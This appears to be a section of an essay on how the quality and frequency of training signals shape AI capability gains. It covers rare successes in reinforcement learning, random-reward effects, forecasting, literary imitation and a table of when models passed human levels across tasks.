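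*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found a similar limit in physics. After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model had learned all 10 of the physical mechanisms it had originally got right more than 10% of the time, but only 6 of the 32 it had got right less than 0.5% of the time. Some of those rare successes were coincidences, so rewarding them would have reinforced bad reasoning. Using a different reward or training for longer did not change the limit.

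*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, any training method may in the worst case need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model. If a solution requires 20 choices with 10 options each, there are 10²⁰ combinations to search. Rewarding each correct choice would cut that to at most 200 trials. In this example, it is hard to separate the limits of the training signal from those of the base model, because a more detailed signal reduces the ability the model needs at the start.

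Developers can also improve the starting model. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) trains a model on a combination of its own reasoning and expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a model needs some outside structure on hard problems before it can learn from rewards. In *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张 reports Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra as saying that training on large amounts of artificial reasoning data takes a model about 80% of the way to its final performance before reinforcement learning starts.

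A model could still surpass people. If a base model's rare best answers are better than human work, making them common is enough, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 16. But Lee's condition of a near-human start does change, because training depends on how often the model succeeds at all, and a model with a near-human average may still never succeed on the hardest problems.

### Why random rewards raised scores

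A model's score can rise without the training signal teaching it anything. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score. Rewarding wrong answers also raised it, by 24.1 points, most of the gain from rewarding correct ones.

Before training with random rewards, the model already reasoned by writing Python code in about 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and those answers were more often right. After the training, it did this more than 90% of the time. Llama models, which benefited little if at all from this training, lacked the habit.

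Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because training limits how much each update can raise a token's probability. If the probability can grow by at most a fifth per update, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. The limit never affects a token at 85%, because a fifth more would be 102%. Random rewards push probabilities up as often as down, but common tokens keep more of the upward pushes. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced the gain.

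The random-reward result suggests that an improvement isn't always evidence of a good training signal. The signal may still matter, because random rewards can only strengthen what a model already tends to do. Researchers can separate the signal's effect from this strengthening by running a random-reward control and testing more than one family of models.

### Practice has to be cheap to repeat

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that for models to learn a task quickly, it must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that a model can attempt it many times, in parallel, from the same starting point. He uses this to explain why models had been much slower to learn to operate a computer than to learn coding or mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through.

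A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but in mid-2026 this still took a lot of human work. Patel accepts that other things also slow progress in computer use, including a shortage of good visual training data. Willison (2025) quotes a similar set of conditions from Andrej Karpathy, who wants training environments to be resettable, efficient and rewardable.

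Repetition matters because each attempt provides so little information. A verdict of right or wrong carries one bit when success and failure are equally likely, and less otherwise. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits. The trained model in Zhang's experiment wrote about 6,500 tokens per answer. A verdict on an answer of that length still yields at most one bit, whereas copying gives feedback on every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning. Millidge sees an advantage in the single bit because it concerns what matters, while copying also trains the model on every irrelevant detail.

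Both points can be true, and together they favour tasks that a model can attempt quickly and often. AlphaGo Zero's training, for example, needed well over a trillion simulated lines of play. Patel's hard cases are building a company, winning a lawsuit and helping a candidate win an election. The outcome usually becomes clear, but that may take years, and nobody can rerun the election with one speech changed.

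Patel doesn't treat this as a permanent barrier. Models that program well enough could build the copies themselves, and the Dwarkesh Podcast also discusses ways to learn from a single long session without outside evaluation. The model that can see the session acts as a teacher, and the same model without the session learns to match its predictions. By November, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

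### Deciding what to reward

John Schulman led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models still hold research back where their judgment is weak or they can't check themselves well enough. According to 张, Schulman also expects that defining what we want will be the last part left to people, even if AI does all the technical work. Developers need large teams for the later stages of training because people have to decide how a model should behave in so many situations.

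In the same interview, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that AI can optimise a target researchers have already specified, but that a paradigm change in science often depends on choosing a new target. O'Neill's example was the move from training programs on games to training them to predict the next token of text. Schulman recalled that early researchers at OpenAI had doubted that next-token prediction would lead to intelligence, because the interesting parts of a text make up so little of the loss.

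This mostly explains where good signals come from, rather than competing with the signal as the explanation for what holds models back. It also explains why a signal can be perfectly accurate and still be inadequate, as when Lean approved valid proofs of theorems that weren't worth proving. Schulman doesn't think the difficulty will last long in practice, and estimated that AI would take three to four years to surpass top experts at all intellectual work done on a computer.

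### Forecasting: letting the world decide

Forecasting has an exact signal that needs no judge, because the event either happens or doesn't. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is 70%, the average scores are:

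- 0.25 for a forecast of 50%
- 0.21 for a forecast of 70%
- 0.25 for a forecast of 90%

The best strategy is therefore to state the true probability. But a single outcome is weak evidence of skill. On questions like this one, the average advantage of the 70% forecaster over the 90% forecaster reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent outcomes.

Forecasting differs from running a company because a forecast normally doesn't change the event. So although real events happen only once, which seems to make forecasting one of Patel's hard cases, developers can use one outcome to score a thousand attempts at the same question. They can also train a model on questions that closed after its training data ends.

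In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before. They clearly beat the people who entered, but not necessarily the best forecasters. In Metaculus's separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

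The contest doesn't show that a forecasting signal led to the systems' performance. A system can forecast well because it is built on a capable general model that reads a lot of news, even if its developers didn't train it on past questions.

### Literary writing: whose "better"?

In fiction, the people who supply the training signal may disagree about what it should reward. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked graduate-trained writers and leading AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers compared the passages without knowing which were human. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers had mixed views. A reward model trained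 on the ordinary readers' choices would have rewarded a lot of writing that the experts disliked.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Experts now preferred the model's passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrower one for quality. This poses a problem for Lee's claim, because the model was trained only to imitate, with no signal for which writing was better. It probably won because it was copying award-winning authors and competing against other people who were imitating them. It didn't beat the authors themselves, and a short passage doesn't test whether it could sustain a novel.

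A training signal for expert taste seems possible. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences based on edits to writing. It matched 74% of the 4,729 judgments in a separate benchmark of writing quality, while leading general models did little better than chance. When it was used to choose among possible revisions of a draft, experienced writers preferred its choices 66% of the time.

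Comparing two passages at a time still misses faults that appear only across many. Schulman observed that models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same themes and character names. Each story might win its own comparison, even if someone who read twenty of them would tire of the repetition.

### How rapid is "rapidly"?

| Task | Source of the signal | Near human level | Past human level | Past whom |
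|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Game results, though early programs relied on hand-written rules | 1988 | 1997 | The world champion |
| Go | Game results | 2015 | 2016 | Lee Sedol |
| Reddit summaries | Human comparisons | 2020 | 2020 | The posts' authors |
| Competition mathematics | Known answers and checked proofs | 2024 | 2025 | The best human score on the 2024 Putnam |
| Open problems in mathematics | Proof checker, with training unpublished | Unclear | 2026 | Mathematicians who had tried them |
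| Persuasion by text | No published reward for persuasion | Unclear | 2026 | Elite debaters and canvassers |
| Forecasting | Real events | 2026 | 2026 | Human entrants in one contest |
| Imitating an author | Copying | 2025 | 2025 | Graduate-trained writers |
| Operating a computer | Checkable, but costly to repeat | Unclear | Not shown | – |
| Any video game | Usually the game's own goals | Unclear | Not yet | – |

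In most of the recent cases with clear dates, models went from near human level to past it within about two years. AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee Sedol in about five months, gaining roughly 600 Elo points. In chess, nine years passed between a program's first tournament win over a grandmaster and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

Steady progress can look sudden when it crosses the human range. In the September interview, Patel noted that chess programs' ratings have risen in nearly a straight line since the 1980s, while the best human players went from always winning to never winning. As a program climbs from 400 Elo points below the champion to 400 above, its expected score against them rises from about 9% to about 91%. That 800-point climb takes 16 years at 50 points a year, but would take about seven months at AlphaGo's pace. A good training signal can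 speed up the climb, but so can more computation or a better base model. O'Neill also described individual tasks jumping from a 0.5% success rate to 90% during reinforcement learning, while the average over many tasks rose smoothly.

In some ways, the table makes Lee's claim look better supported than it is. It contains mostly successes, and a task on which models are stuck has no date in the fourth column. The groups of people that models are compared with also differ so much that the order in which models passed them is hard to interpret. Models beat human-written Reddit summaries with a noisy signal five years before they beat the best Putnam score with much better signals, because the summaries were far easier to beat.

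Video games are the hardest case for the view that the training signal holds models back, because many have clear goals and developers can run them cheaply and in parallel. They meet both Patel's condition and Lee's. Yet in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil did not expect AI that can beat any game on the Steam store until 2027. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback* cites NetHack, a long and unforgiving dungeon game, as one that stayed hard while AI gradually overtook people at games in general. A beginner almost never finishes it, so a reward for winning would give a model almost nothing to learn from. The limit here is again the base model. A dense reward for exploring might help, or it might teach the model to wander.

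Erdil made the same forecast for robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but a robot has to practise in real time unless it learns in a simulation.

Work on open problems in mathematics suggests that models are also limited by how much computation they can use on one answer. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, with 10,000 agents that wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 13 million tokens per agent. Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that performance on almost any reasoning benchmark rises with the time a model spends thinking. The same trained model can therefore fall short of experts with less computation and surpass them with more, without any change to its training signal. It still needs a way to choose which attempts to keep, such as a proof checker.
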